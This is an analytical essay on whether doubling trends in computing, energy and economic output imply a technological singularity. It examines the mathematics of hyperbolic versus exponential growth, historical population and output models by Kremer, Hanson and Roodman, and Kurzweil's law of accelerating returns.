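# Do exponential trends in computing, energy and robotics point to a technological singularity?

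## The argument from doubling times and the mathematics behind it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes so fast that people can no longer foresee or follow it. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten credits Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, with first calling this a singularity (*Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Princeton CITP). The inventor Ray Kurzweil then popularized the word in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045.

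Good reasoned from what a clever machine could do. Many people now reason from growth rates instead. Computing power for AI, solar capacity and battery storage have doubled again and again, at intervals of months or a few years, and some observers conclude that a singularity is close. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Several key technologies double at short, regular intervals.
2. These technologies feed one another: progress in one makes progress in the others faster.
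3. So technological change as a whole accelerates.
4. So a singularity is near, or has already begun.

Researchers can use data to check whether technologies follow doubling trends and whether they help one another advance. The conclusions that progress is accelerating in general, and that this acceleration leads to a singularity, are inferences that depend on what kind of growth the doublings produce together.

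### Who argues this way

Rational Optimist Society's *Has the singularity begun?*, a 2026 newsletter essay, compares growth curves across several technologies. By its figures, AI systems went from working alone for 36 seconds to completing tasks that take an expert 14.5 hours, and the length doubles about every four months. The computing power behind the best models has grown 65-million-fold since 2016. The price of a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) fell from 37.50 dollars to 14 cents in three years at the same level of quality. Solar modules fell from 2 dollars a watt in 2010 to 10 cents, and the cost of storing electricity fell by 99 percent in thirty years. Sequencing a human genome once cost 2.7 billion dollars and now costs 100. The essay also covers robotaxis, delivery drones and rockets, and it describes every chart as a long flat line followed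 by a "whoosh" that we are now living in.

Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Waymo, the robotaxi company, took 16 years to reach its first 100 million driverless miles and seven months to add the next 100 million. This doesn't show that its doubling time has shortened. A fleet whose total mileage had doubled every seven months all along would show the same contrast, because growing from almost nothing to 100 million miles takes many doublings, and growing from 100 million to 200 million takes one. The essay's figures for computing power are also slightly inconsistent. Growth of 65-million-fold over ten years is 26 doublings, or one every four to five months, but the essay gives a doubling time of six months.

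The essay gives one example to support its claim that the trends feed each other. Better AI could bring fusion power sooner, and fusion could then power AI. This loop is still hypothetical because, as the essay acknowledges, no fusion reactor yet delivers electricity to a grid.

In his June 2025 blog essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI head Sam Altman pointed to scientists who reported being two or three times as productive with AI, but he thought the use of AI for AI research mattered more than anything else. If a decade of research could be done in a year or a month, he argued, the rate of progress would obviously change. He called the present state "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and conceded that it was not the same as an AI system rewriting its own code unaided. He also described other self-reinforcing loops. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message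 to an anxious public* combines these into one loop, in which AI improves research, research yields better AI and robots, and these build the infrastructure for still more powerful AI. *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi's passage-by-passage critique of the essay, quotes its opening: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

Claims about the singularity became shorter and blunter in 2026. On 4 January, Elon Musk posted "We have entered the Singularity" on X, according to the blogger Pa Rock (2026). Within days he said much the same on the Moonshots podcast, describing the singularity as "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon" (LaPresse, 2026). On 31 January he was more modest, writing of "Just the very early stages of the singularity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). His record on AI dates is poor. He had predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly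 AI that matches people across the board) by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 after 2025 had passed (Electrek, 2026).

Altman said "We are now, like, in the singularity" in an interview on the Relentless podcast, released on the weekend of 25 July 2026. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported this two days later.

Patrick Collison's claim that the singularity began in early 2026 lost its caveat as it was repeated. Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, told the talk show TBPN on 24 February 2026 that people might look back on the first quarter of the year as the first quarter of the singularity, but that this could also come to seem completely delusional, according to TBPN Digest's *Stripe Collison brothers reveal 34% growth, tender offer* (2026). The Rational Optimist Society quotes the prediction without the caveat. By the end of April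 Collison had dropped it too, announcing "day 119 of the singularity", counted from 1 January, at a Stripe event transcribed in Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*. In August the date appeared in a letter to investors, obtained by Axios for *Scoop* (2026), which also called singularity "a fuzzy and perhaps already overworked term". Gizmodo's *What If This Was How You Found Out The Singularity Has Begun?* identifies a large rise in the rate at which people start new firms as the letter's only meaningful evidence, and adds that people who announce a singularity tend to have a financial stake in it.

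Other heads of AI laboratories speak more cautiously. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on "standing in the foothills of the singularity" and reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the phrase "the AI exponential". The article also notes that humans still select the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure, so the loop that Altman described is not fully automated.

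### Three things the word can mean

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knew, none of the speakers had defined "singularity". He tried several definitions, including technology beyond human control, a merger of humans with machines, and Good's ultraintelligent machine, and found that the present meets none of them. Three meanings matter for an argument from growth curves.

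In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity goes to infinity. A growth curve has one if it rises past every finite level before some fixed date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) studies such curves as models of AI that improves AI, but he doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The curve may fit well for a while, perhaps across many orders of magnitude, until factors outside the model become more important. Physicists likewise treat infinities in their theories as signs of where a theory stops working.

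The word can also mean a horizon of prediction, a time beyond which people cannot see what will happen. This is the sense behind the comparison with a black hole, whose event horizon hides everything inside it. (Musk uses the same image for something else, namely that there is no way back.)

"Singularity" often just means very fast growth. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that people commonly apply the word to any rapid takeoff of AI, whether or not the curve has a mathematical singularity. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made a similar point in a comment under Felten's post. He asked whether growth could still reach 10 or even 100 percent a year, and thought most people would count a very large increase as a singularity.

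An event can be a singularity in one of these senses without being one in the others. If the world economy reliably doubled every year, that would be a singularity in the sense of very fast growth, but the economy's size would remain finite at every date and would be quite easy to predict. A single unforeseen invention could make the future unpredictable without changing any growth rate.

### Kinds of growth

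A quantity that grows by a fraction $g$ each year doubles every $\ln 2/\ln(1+g)$ years. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years. Axios reports that Stripe's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 41 percent higher than a year earlier. At that rate, it would double in about two years.

Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays the same. That happens when the increase at each moment is proportional to the amount already there:

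$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA, \qquad A(t) = A_0 e^{kt}$$

The doubling time is then $\ln 2/k$, however large $A$ has become. Economists get a wider family of curves by raising $A$ to a power:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

If $r$ is 0, growth is linear, and if $r$ is ½ it is quadratic. For every $r$ below 1 growth falls short of an exponential, and each doubling takes longer than the last. At $r = 1$ the curve is exponential. Above 1 the growth rate itself rises with $A$, and the solution is a hyperbola:

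$$A(t) = A_0\left(1 - \frac{t}{t^*}\right)^{-1/(r-1)}, \qquad t^* = \frac{1}{(r-1)\,k\,A_0^{\,r-1}}$$

At time $t^*$ the bracket reaches zero and $A$ goes to infinity, which is a finite-time singularity. Each doubling takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before, so with $r = 2$ each takes half as long. Ord describes a 1985 toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff that behaves like this. In the model, AI does the research that makes computers faster, so each doubling of speed halves the wait for the next one. If the first doubling takes two years, all of them together take $2 + 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots = 4$ years.

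The argument for a singularity depends heavily on whether the doubling time shrinks. A quantity that doubles every two years doubles 20 times in forty years, growing by a factor of $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576. It grows by the same factor in the next forty years, but if the doubling time stays constant, it never becomes infinite.

Now let the first doubling take two years and each later one 20 percent less than the one before. All the doublings together, infinitely many of them, take

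$$2 + 1.6 + 1.28 + \dots = \frac{2}{1-0.8} = 10 \text{ years}$$

This is hyperbolic growth with $r$ at about 1.32. Such a model has to fail before its predicted date, because the fortieth doubling would take about three hours and the hundredth about 16 milliseconds, too little time to build a chip factory or a power station.

It's tempting to conclude that any steady shrinking of the doubling time leads to infinity at some date. It doesn't, and Ord gives the general test. Let the growth be $dA/dt = f(A)$, where $f$ can be any function that stays positive. To climb by a small amount $dA$ takes a time of $dA/f(A)$. Adding up all these times, from the starting level to infinity, gives

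$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

The curve reaches infinity at a finite date only if the integral converges, and the value of the integral gives that date. The integral converges for $kA^r$ with $r$ above 1, but for an exponential it is a logarithm, which grows without limit.

Ord's intermediate case is $f(A) = A \log A$. The growth rate is now $\log A$, which rises without limit, so $A$ eventually outgrows every exponential. But the integral of $1/(A \log A)$ is $\log \log A$, which also grows without limit, though extremely slowly. The solution is therefore a double exponential, $A(t) = A_0^{e^t}$, which has no singularity. The $n$th doubling takes a time roughly proportional to $1/n$, and the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ has no finite value.

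The table shows how many years a quantity takes to double a given number of times, if the first doubling always takes two years.

| Doublings | Growth | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 20 percent shorter | $n$th doubling takes $2/n$ years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32-fold | 10 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| 10 | about a thousandfold | 20 | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| 20 | about a millionfold | 40 | 9.9 | 7.2 |
| 100 | about $10^{30}$-fold | 200 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
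| infinitely many | infinite | never | 10 | never |

The growth in the last column never becomes infinite, but it reaches a millionfold increase almost three years before the growth that does. Whether a curve has a finite-time singularity depends on how it eventually behaves, which ten or twenty doublings of data can hardly settle. Those doublings are also the part of the curve that would matter to anyone living through it.

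It is less clear how seriously to take the middle case. Ord concedes that it occupies a narrow zone, since changing $A \log A$ to $A (\log A)^2$ brings the singularity back. He finds it plausible if $A$ is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of $A$, because they learn a little from one another. He discovered that Kurzweil had preferred the same formula in 2003, reasoning that a finite world could hardly yield infinite knowledge. Ord also shows that the zone becomes much wider if feedback runs in separate rounds with a minimum length.

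Real growth can bend the other way as well. Subtract from the exponential a term that is tiny at first:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA - \frac{kA^2}{K}$$

The result is a logistic curve, or S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling $K$. Its growth rate is $k(1 - A/K)$. A quantity that starts at a millionth of its ceiling doubles more than sixteen times before that rate has dropped by a tenth. During that time the data look exponential, and the ceiling can't be inferred from them. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend hyperbolic growth into an S-shape too, usually well before the singularity, but say nobody knows when those frictions will set in for AI research.

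A good fit to a curve therefore proves little by itself, and the choice of curve can determine in advance whether the fit predicts a singularity. In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen fits a hyperbola to several AI measures, including tokens per dollar and the share of code that AI writes. He rejects an exponential because it would mean waiting forever, and writes, "We need a function that hits infinity at a finite time." A hyperbola fitted to data that curve upward gives a finite date even if the growth is only exponential.

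Exponential trends that merely add to or multiply one another's effects do not make the growth rate climb indefinitely. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three. Multiplied together, these come to about elevenfold growth a year. The three factors alone double in about 20, 9 and 8 months, while their product doubles in about three and a half. The combined growth is much faster but still exponential, with a constant doubling time. For the growth rate to keep climbing, the output of the process has to raise the growth rate of its own inputs.

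Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* explains that on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by a fixed factor, exponential growth is a straight line and super-exponential growth curves upward. It adds that a shift from one exponential to a faster one also produces an upward bend, between two straight lines. Doubling times shrink during the shift and then hold steady again, so someone who sees only the bend can mistake it for the start of endless acceleration.

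### The knee of the curve

On an ordinary chart, an exponential looks flat for most of its length and then turns sharply upward. People call this turn the knee, and the Rational Optimist Society's "whoosh" is the same thing. On a forty-year chart of the quantity that doubles every two years, the last ten years account for 97 percent of the rise, whichever forty years the chart covers.

The blogger amitp wrote in 2005 that "exponential curves do not have knees." The point where such a curve seems to turn sharply upward moves when the chart's scale changes, and it always falls near the right-hand edge, so the turn seems recent. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay in The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly argued that someone who drew such a chart in 1800 would have found the singularity imminent then, and that someone who draws one in a thousand years will find the same. Charts by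 Philip Winston show that when the time axis is extended by ten years, the stretch that had looked vertical looks flat and a new vertical stretch appears at the end. Kelly concluded that the singularity is a phantom that appears whenever people look back along an exponential. He reposted the essay twenty years later, with a preface that calls the idea "an ongoing illusion".

Felten reached the same conclusion by considering doubling times. A bank account that pays 1 percent interest grows exponentially and doubles in about 70 years. Exponential growth is common in nature and society, so a quantity is not special just because it grows exponentially. A literal singularity would need a doubling time that shrinks to zero. Felten knew of no theoretical reason to expect one, and he thought that virtually nothing in the world grows faster than exponentially over time. Christiano disputed this last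 claim in his comment, writing that growth has been roughly exponential since 1950 but that almost every measure of human output has grown faster than that over longer periods. Their disagreement is about history. Ord's example supports Felten's mathematics and makes his condition more precise, because it shows that the doubling time must shrink to zero fast enough.

Within months, Kurzweil (2006) replied to Kelly in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*. He accepted that "an exponential looks the same everywhere" but said he had never meant that growth would become infinite. He was comparing the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are finite but large enough to make it hard to see past. Smooth growth can still have explosive effects. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, then to 40,000 and 80,000, a few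 thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million nodes to 20, 40 and 80 million and changed the world, although the two periods look identical on a logarithmic chart.

They also argued over a chart in Kurzweil's book that plots major events in biological and technological evolution. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall on a straight line. The journalist Kevin Drum had extended the line to the present, which put the singularity at "now". Kelly observed that extending a chart of this kind always gives that result. Kurzweil agreed, and called the extension invalid for that reason. He wrote that a straight line can be extended into the future only if the time axis is evenly spaced and the technology behind the trend does not saturate.

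Kelly seems right about the shape of the curve, and Kurzweil concedes this. Kurzweil argues instead from the level, saying that something happens when computing power, or the number of connected machines, passes a threshold. That may well be true, but then the argument depends on the threshold. A doubling time can be used to work out the year in which computers will perform some number of operations per second, but not what they will be able to do with them, and two people who agree on every doubling time may disagree completely about that.

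Kelly's objection also doesn't apply to hyperbolic growth, because a hyperbola has a special date that stays the same at any scale. Nat Friedman, a technology investor who now works at Meta, described something similar when he told Collison that "this is the slow part", before the curve "elbows up with self-improvement". He predicts that growth will speed up once human researchers are replaced by AI systems, which don't need to hold meetings or sleep. Unlike the knee of an exponential curve, this elbow would show on a logarithmic chart, so his prediction can be tested.

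A short doubling time therefore never settles whether the doubling time itself is shrinking or whether the growth would speed up everything else. Answering the first question requires comparing successive doublings over a period long enough to tell a lasting trend from a transition between two steady rates. The second depends partly on whether the thing that grows is an input to its own production or to that of other goods, and whether some other input stays scarce. Robotaxi mileage, for example, could double every seven months for years without making solar panels or chips any cheaper. In *The scary, scary singularity* (August 2026), McDonald takes the feedback argument seriously enough to be frightened by it. He describes people in the technology industry who expect the world economy to double in four years, then in one, then several times a year. It now doubles about every twenty years,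 and as far as he could tell, AI had not yet sped up its growth.

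## World population and output over the long run

Felten and Christiano disagreed about whether anything in history has grown faster than exponentially. World population did, for a very long time. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer estimated that it grew by less than 0.00073 percent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, 0.037 percent from then until the year 1, and 0.073 percent from the year 1 to 1600. At those rates, population doubles in about 95,000, 1,900 and 950 years. In the 1960s it grew by 2 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in about 34 years.

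World output followed a similar path. A blog post, *Hyperbolic growth*, lists how long each doubling since the year 0 took:

| Doubling completed in | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |
| not yet complete when the post appeared | more than 20 |

The doubling time shrank for most of two thousand years, then began to lengthen about fifty years ago.

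### The doomsday equation

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, published an article in *Science* called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food. The three engineers suspected that people are different. People communicate, so they can join forces against nature, and a larger population may cope better than a small one. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population $N$:

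$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a_0 N^{1+1/k}$$

They fitted this to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and found $k = 0.99$. The exponent is then almost exactly 2, which makes the curve a hyperbola:

$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

The typical error was about 7 percent. The population goes to infinity when $t$ reaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. That date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the exact day was presumably a joke, and Kremer took it as one.

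For more than thirty years, the actual population was larger than the formula's value. The table gives both in billions, with Kremer's figures up to 1990 and rounded modern estimates after that.

| Start of year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The curves for actual and projected population crossed in the mid-1990s. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) puts the crossing at around 1993, but Brad Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994.

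The date has now passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive. Like any hyperbola, the formula had to fail before its date. By 2023 it required the population to double in less than two years. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of humanity, so each would have needed to bear four children in that time.

Von Foerster and his colleagues wanted governments to prevent this by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The rate is now slightly below half the 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK. The United Nations expects population to peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly, as Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026) reports.

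### More people, more ideas

The 1960 article offered little explanation for its equation beyond the remark about communication. Kremer derived almost the same equation from an economic model with two main assumptions.

The first concerns ideas. Inventing a better plough costs the same whether ten people or ten million go on to use it. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people make twice as many inventions, and all of them can use every one. The level of technology $A$ then grows at a rate proportional to the population $p$, where $g$ stands for each person's research productivity:

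$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = g\,p$$

The second assumption comes from the economist Thomas Malthus. Output is $A p^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ below 1, because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is therefore $A p^{\alpha-1}$. When it rises above a certain level $\bar{y}$ the population grows, and when it drops below that level the population shrinks. So the population settles at

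$$p = \left(\frac{A}{\bar{y}}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Better technology in this world makes people more numerous but no richer. It also means that population grows $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as fast as technology, and putting the two assumptions together gives

$$\frac{1}{p}\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p$$

More people have more ideas, which raise output. Higher output feeds more people, and the larger population produces ideas faster. The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population, which gives von Foerster's hyperbola.

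Kremer compared population growth rates with population levels over a million years and found that each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth. He also considered a rival explanation, in which the growth rate of technology depends on the existing level of technology and not on population. To match the historical record, that growth rate would have to rise with roughly the cube of the level. Technology had doubled since the Second World War, so under this explanation it should have been growing about eight times as fast, but no such increase occurred.

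Kremer's most interesting test compares regions that lost contact with one another around 10,000 BC, when the ice sheets melted and the sea covered the land bridges. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have developed better technology. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas ranked second on both measures, with 0.36 people per square kilometre, and mainland Australia third, with 0.03. Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and, by Kremer's account, the means of making fire. The last people on tiny Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer calculates that if population had no effect, the chance of the five regions ranking in exactly this order would be 1 in 120.

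That figure probably overstates the evidence. It is based on every order being equally likely, but large landmasses also offer more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking without any effect of population on invention. The model also fits the quantities less well than the order. To match the Old World's population growth from 10,000 BC to 1500, the effect of population on growth must be more than six times as strong as Kremer estimated from the world data. Even then, the model predicts only 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas. He suggests that the cause may be poor early population estimates, differences in land quality or the simple model itself.

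### Why the loop broke

In the simple model, population jumps at once to whatever number technology can feed. In Kremer's fuller version, population takes time to grow. People have more surviving children as they escape poverty, but beyond some level of income they have fewer. He gives several reasons: higher wages mean that parents give up more income when they spend time on children, education becomes more important, and women's time in particular becomes more valuable.

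This version of the loop brings about its own end. Technological progress speeds up as population grows, and population growth can keep pace only if incomes creep up. Eventually incomes reach the level at which population grows fastest. Technological progress keeps accelerating, but population growth can no longer keep pace, so the extra output raises income per person. Richer families then have fewer children. Demographers call the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition.

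Hyperbolic population growth would have ended even without falling fertility, because humans can only reproduce so fast. Once growth reached that limit, the doubling time would have stopped shrinking and population would have grown exponentially. The demographic transition had a larger effect because it made the doubling time longer. Population growth has dropped from 2 percent a year in the 1960s to less than 1 percent now.

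The effect of population on technology depends on how much past inventions help with new ones. Kremer discusses a variant, proposed by the economist Charles Jones, in which each further percentage gain in technology takes more research than the last. With Kremer's illustrative numbers, technology eventually grows twice as fast as population. If population stopped growing, the growth rate of technology would then drift towards zero.

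Income per person in the richest countries has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, according to a report on explosive growth by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The report argues that growth stopped accelerating in the late nineteenth century because extra output no longer led to extra workers. Capital and technology continued to accumulate, but without growing labour they did not have increasing returns.

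### Three steps instead of one curve

Acceleration over ten thousand years could also come from a few sudden changes with steady growth in between. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised until 2000, fitted such a sequence to estimates of world output since two million BC. He found three "modes":

| Mode | Doubling time | Largest part of the economy from |
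|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The date for industry looks odd, since factories are much older than that. It comes from how Hanson joins the modes. If $x$ is the output of the old mode and $y$ that of the new one, total output is

$$\left(x^a + y^a\right)^{1/a}$$

The faster mode takes over abruptly when $a$ is high and very slowly when $a$ is near zero. Hanson's best fit has $a = 2.4$ for the change to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. It has $a = 0.094$ for the change to industry, which drew workers from farming but also helped it. In this fit, the world was still in the middle of the industrial transition in 2000. His alternative fit is a simple sum of four exponentials, the last two with doubling times of 58 and 15 years.

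Hanson suggests that the economy didn't grow at the faster rate from the start because a new growth mode may need an economy of a certain size or density before it can work. Many parts of an economy grow faster than the whole for a while, but nearly all slow down as they run into the economy's limits. Very rarely, one changes the economy so thoroughly that the whole begins to grow at the new pace.

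Hanson then asked what a fourth mode would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. Farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Applying the same ratios to industry's doubling time of 6.3 years gives a new doubling time of between 1 and 2.5 weeks. The timing of the transition is much less certain. If industry lasted for as much growth as the earlier modes had, the next transition should have come in 1976 or 1996, both before Hanson revised the paper in 2000. Another way of counting growth gave 2067 or 2075. Hanson writes in the abstract only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, which seems suitably cautious for a forecast based on two past transitions.

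His model fits the data better than a hyperbola does, with an average error of 1.7 percent against 10 percent. Some of that advantage comes from having more parameters to adjust. The sum of four exponentials and the three-mode version each have eight, while a hyperbola has three. Hanson also tested the three-mode model using only data up to 1900. It forecast a 22-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, but the actual rise was 37-fold. Since then the model has overestimated growth. At the crossover in 2020, the growth rate should be midway between those of farming and industry, which means output doubling every twelve and a half years. It actually doubles about every twenty.

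### A distribution of possible futures

Fitting a smooth curve to history doesn't show how far real events can stray from it. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, evidently the economic researcher David Roodman, explains that if someone models output as a curve plus an error without specifying anything about the error, every curve fits, because the error can account for any gap.

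Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, therefore built randomness into the growth process. He used a series for gross world product, the total output of the world economy, that goes back to 10,000 BC or earlier. In his model, the growth rate depends on the current size of the economy and on random shocks. Because a shock changes the economy's size, it also affects all later growth. A plague that shrinks the economy, for example, sets back its whole future path. For each date, the model calculates a range of possible outcomes from the level at the previous date.

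Most of the historical figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these ranges, but only about a fifth should if the ranges are right. The ranges seem too wide, perhaps because scholars' estimates of ancient output are smoother than the real economy was.

Starting from 2019, output reaches infinity in nearly all of the model's projected futures, with a median date of 2047, which Roodman (2026) retains in the latest version. Tom Davidson writes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50 percent chance that the world economy will be growing by 30 percent a year or more by 2043, fast enough to double in under three years. He contrasts this with standard extrapolations, which give growth of about 3 percent a year or less.

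Roodman calls the explosion implausible, but he still finds the exercise instructive, because the infinity disappears and explosion can turn into implosion once the model includes natural resources that the economy can use up. He concludes that the world economy tends towards instability over the long term, and that the steady growth of industrial countries over the past century may be a poor guide to the future.

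The slowdown since the 1960s is the hardest part of the record for David Roodman to explain. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), an essay for general readers on Open Philanthropy's website, he says that population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since halved, while output growth slowed less because countries such as China were catching up with richer ones. He admits that this catching up must end some day and that useful ideas may be getting harder to find. But earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of invention, so he leaves open whether this one will too.

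That answer is reasonable about history, but it is a weak defence of the date. A slowdown caused by plague or war ends when the plague or war does, whereas small families are a response to prosperity, and nothing in the record suggests that more prosperity will reverse the trend. The fitted dates have also moved. In 2000, Hanson fitted a hyperbola to output for comparison, and it went to infinity in 2004. Roodman's median date, which comes from a different method and different data, is 43 years later.

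### How good are the old numbers?

Kremer's population estimates for dates before 200 BC come from archaeology and anthropology, and the later ones draw on sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses. He argues that random errors would hide, not create, the pattern his model implies, in which larger populations grow faster. If an estimate is too low, growth over the next century looks too fast, so a small population seems to go with rapid growth. He got similar results with three other sets of population estimates.

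Shared sources are a harder problem than random error, because agreement between datasets means little if they rely on the same source. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), the economist Angus Maddison's widely used estimates draw heavily on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas for the period before 1500. Kremer's main series uses the same atlas.

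Estimates of output before the nineteenth century are even less certain. Hanson relied on a series by the economic historian Brad DeLong (1998), and the table of doublings above is based on DeLong's later estimates. Income per person rose in step with the population growth rate between about 1850 and 1950, so DeLong used population growth to estimate income in earlier periods, which lack modern statistics (Hanson 2000). For most of history, the output series is therefore derived from the population series, and a good fit to both does not count as two pieces of evidence. The version of DeLong's paper hosted by Equitable Growth includes a warning that agreement between estimates doesn't make them correct.

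A related worry is that the arrival of farming and of industry produces the whole result. If those were the only real accelerations, a hyperbola drawn through them would be a poor guide to what comes next. Kremer checked for this and found that his estimate hardly changes when he drops everything before 200 BC. With the full data he finds no significant break at the industrial revolution, although he can find one if he stops in 1960. In some versions of the test, the link between population and growth also disappears for centuries at a time, for example around the Black Death and the Mongol conquests. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor", which is as much a problem for his own steps as for Kremer's curve.

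Even so, growth almost certainly sped up. Even if the estimate of four million people in 10,000 BC is wrong by a factor of three, the average growth rate since then is far above that of the previous hundred thousand years. The shape of the acceleration is much less certain, and the forecasts depend on it. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth over the last half-century, the period with the best data, has fallen well behind the long-run trend.

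### Machines in place of people

Anyone who thinks hyperbolic growth could return has to explain how extra output would again produce extra workers and ideas. The usual answer is machines. Output stopped producing more workers when richer families had fewer children, but it can still pay for more computers and robots, which would add both workers and ideas if they could do what people do, including research. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes hyperbolic growth as being back "as a hypothesis about software", just as the date predicted in 1960 arrived.

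The answer assumes that machines would replace people in nearly every task that matters, because otherwise the tasks left to people would hold back the rest. It also assumes that owners would keep spending the gains on more machines, and that new ideas would not become harder to find so quickly that adding researchers only kept the rate of progress constant. In Kremer's model, land was fixed, and the population could grow only because technology made the land more productive. Machines would similarly need technology that gets more out of energy and materials. Otherwise they would meet the limits that turn Roodman's explosion into implosion.

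Machines would also remove one limit that stopped the earlier hyperbolic growth, because factories may be able to produce machine workers much faster than families can raise children. The doubling time would still have a minimum, but it would be shorter. Researchers cannot estimate this minimum from population history, because the additional workers in that history all had to be born and raised.

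## Computing power per dollar and Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

If machines are to supply the workers and ideas that population growth no longer does, a lot depends on how much computing a dollar buys. Ray Kurzweil based his case for the singularity on this measure. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the calculations per second that 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century delivered per thousand dollars, adjusted for inflation.

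The machines' computing power per dollar curved upward on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth would be a straight line. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year. The machines used five successive kinds of hardware: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil calls each kind a paradigm and argues that when one reaches its limits, another takes over.

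His explanation is a feedback loop in which computers help engineers design better computers. Let $V$ be computing per dollar, $W$ the knowledge of how to build computers, and $N$ the amount that people spend on them. Kurzweil assumes that

$$V = c_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 N V$$

Together these equations give $V$ a growth rate of $c_1 c_2 N$. If spending is constant, so is the growth rate, and the loop by itself makes $V$ grow exponentially. The doubling time shrinks only if spending rises, and Kurzweil assumes that it rises exponentially. $V$ then grows as a double exponential, which, like Ord's intermediate case, has no finite-time singularity. The solution in the essay is a slower curve, apparently because of an algebra error.

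Kurzweil then fitted a double exponential to his machines. In year $t$, a thousand dollars buys this many calculations per second:

$$C(t) = 10^{\,6 \times 3.4^{(t-1900)/100}\, -\, 11}$$

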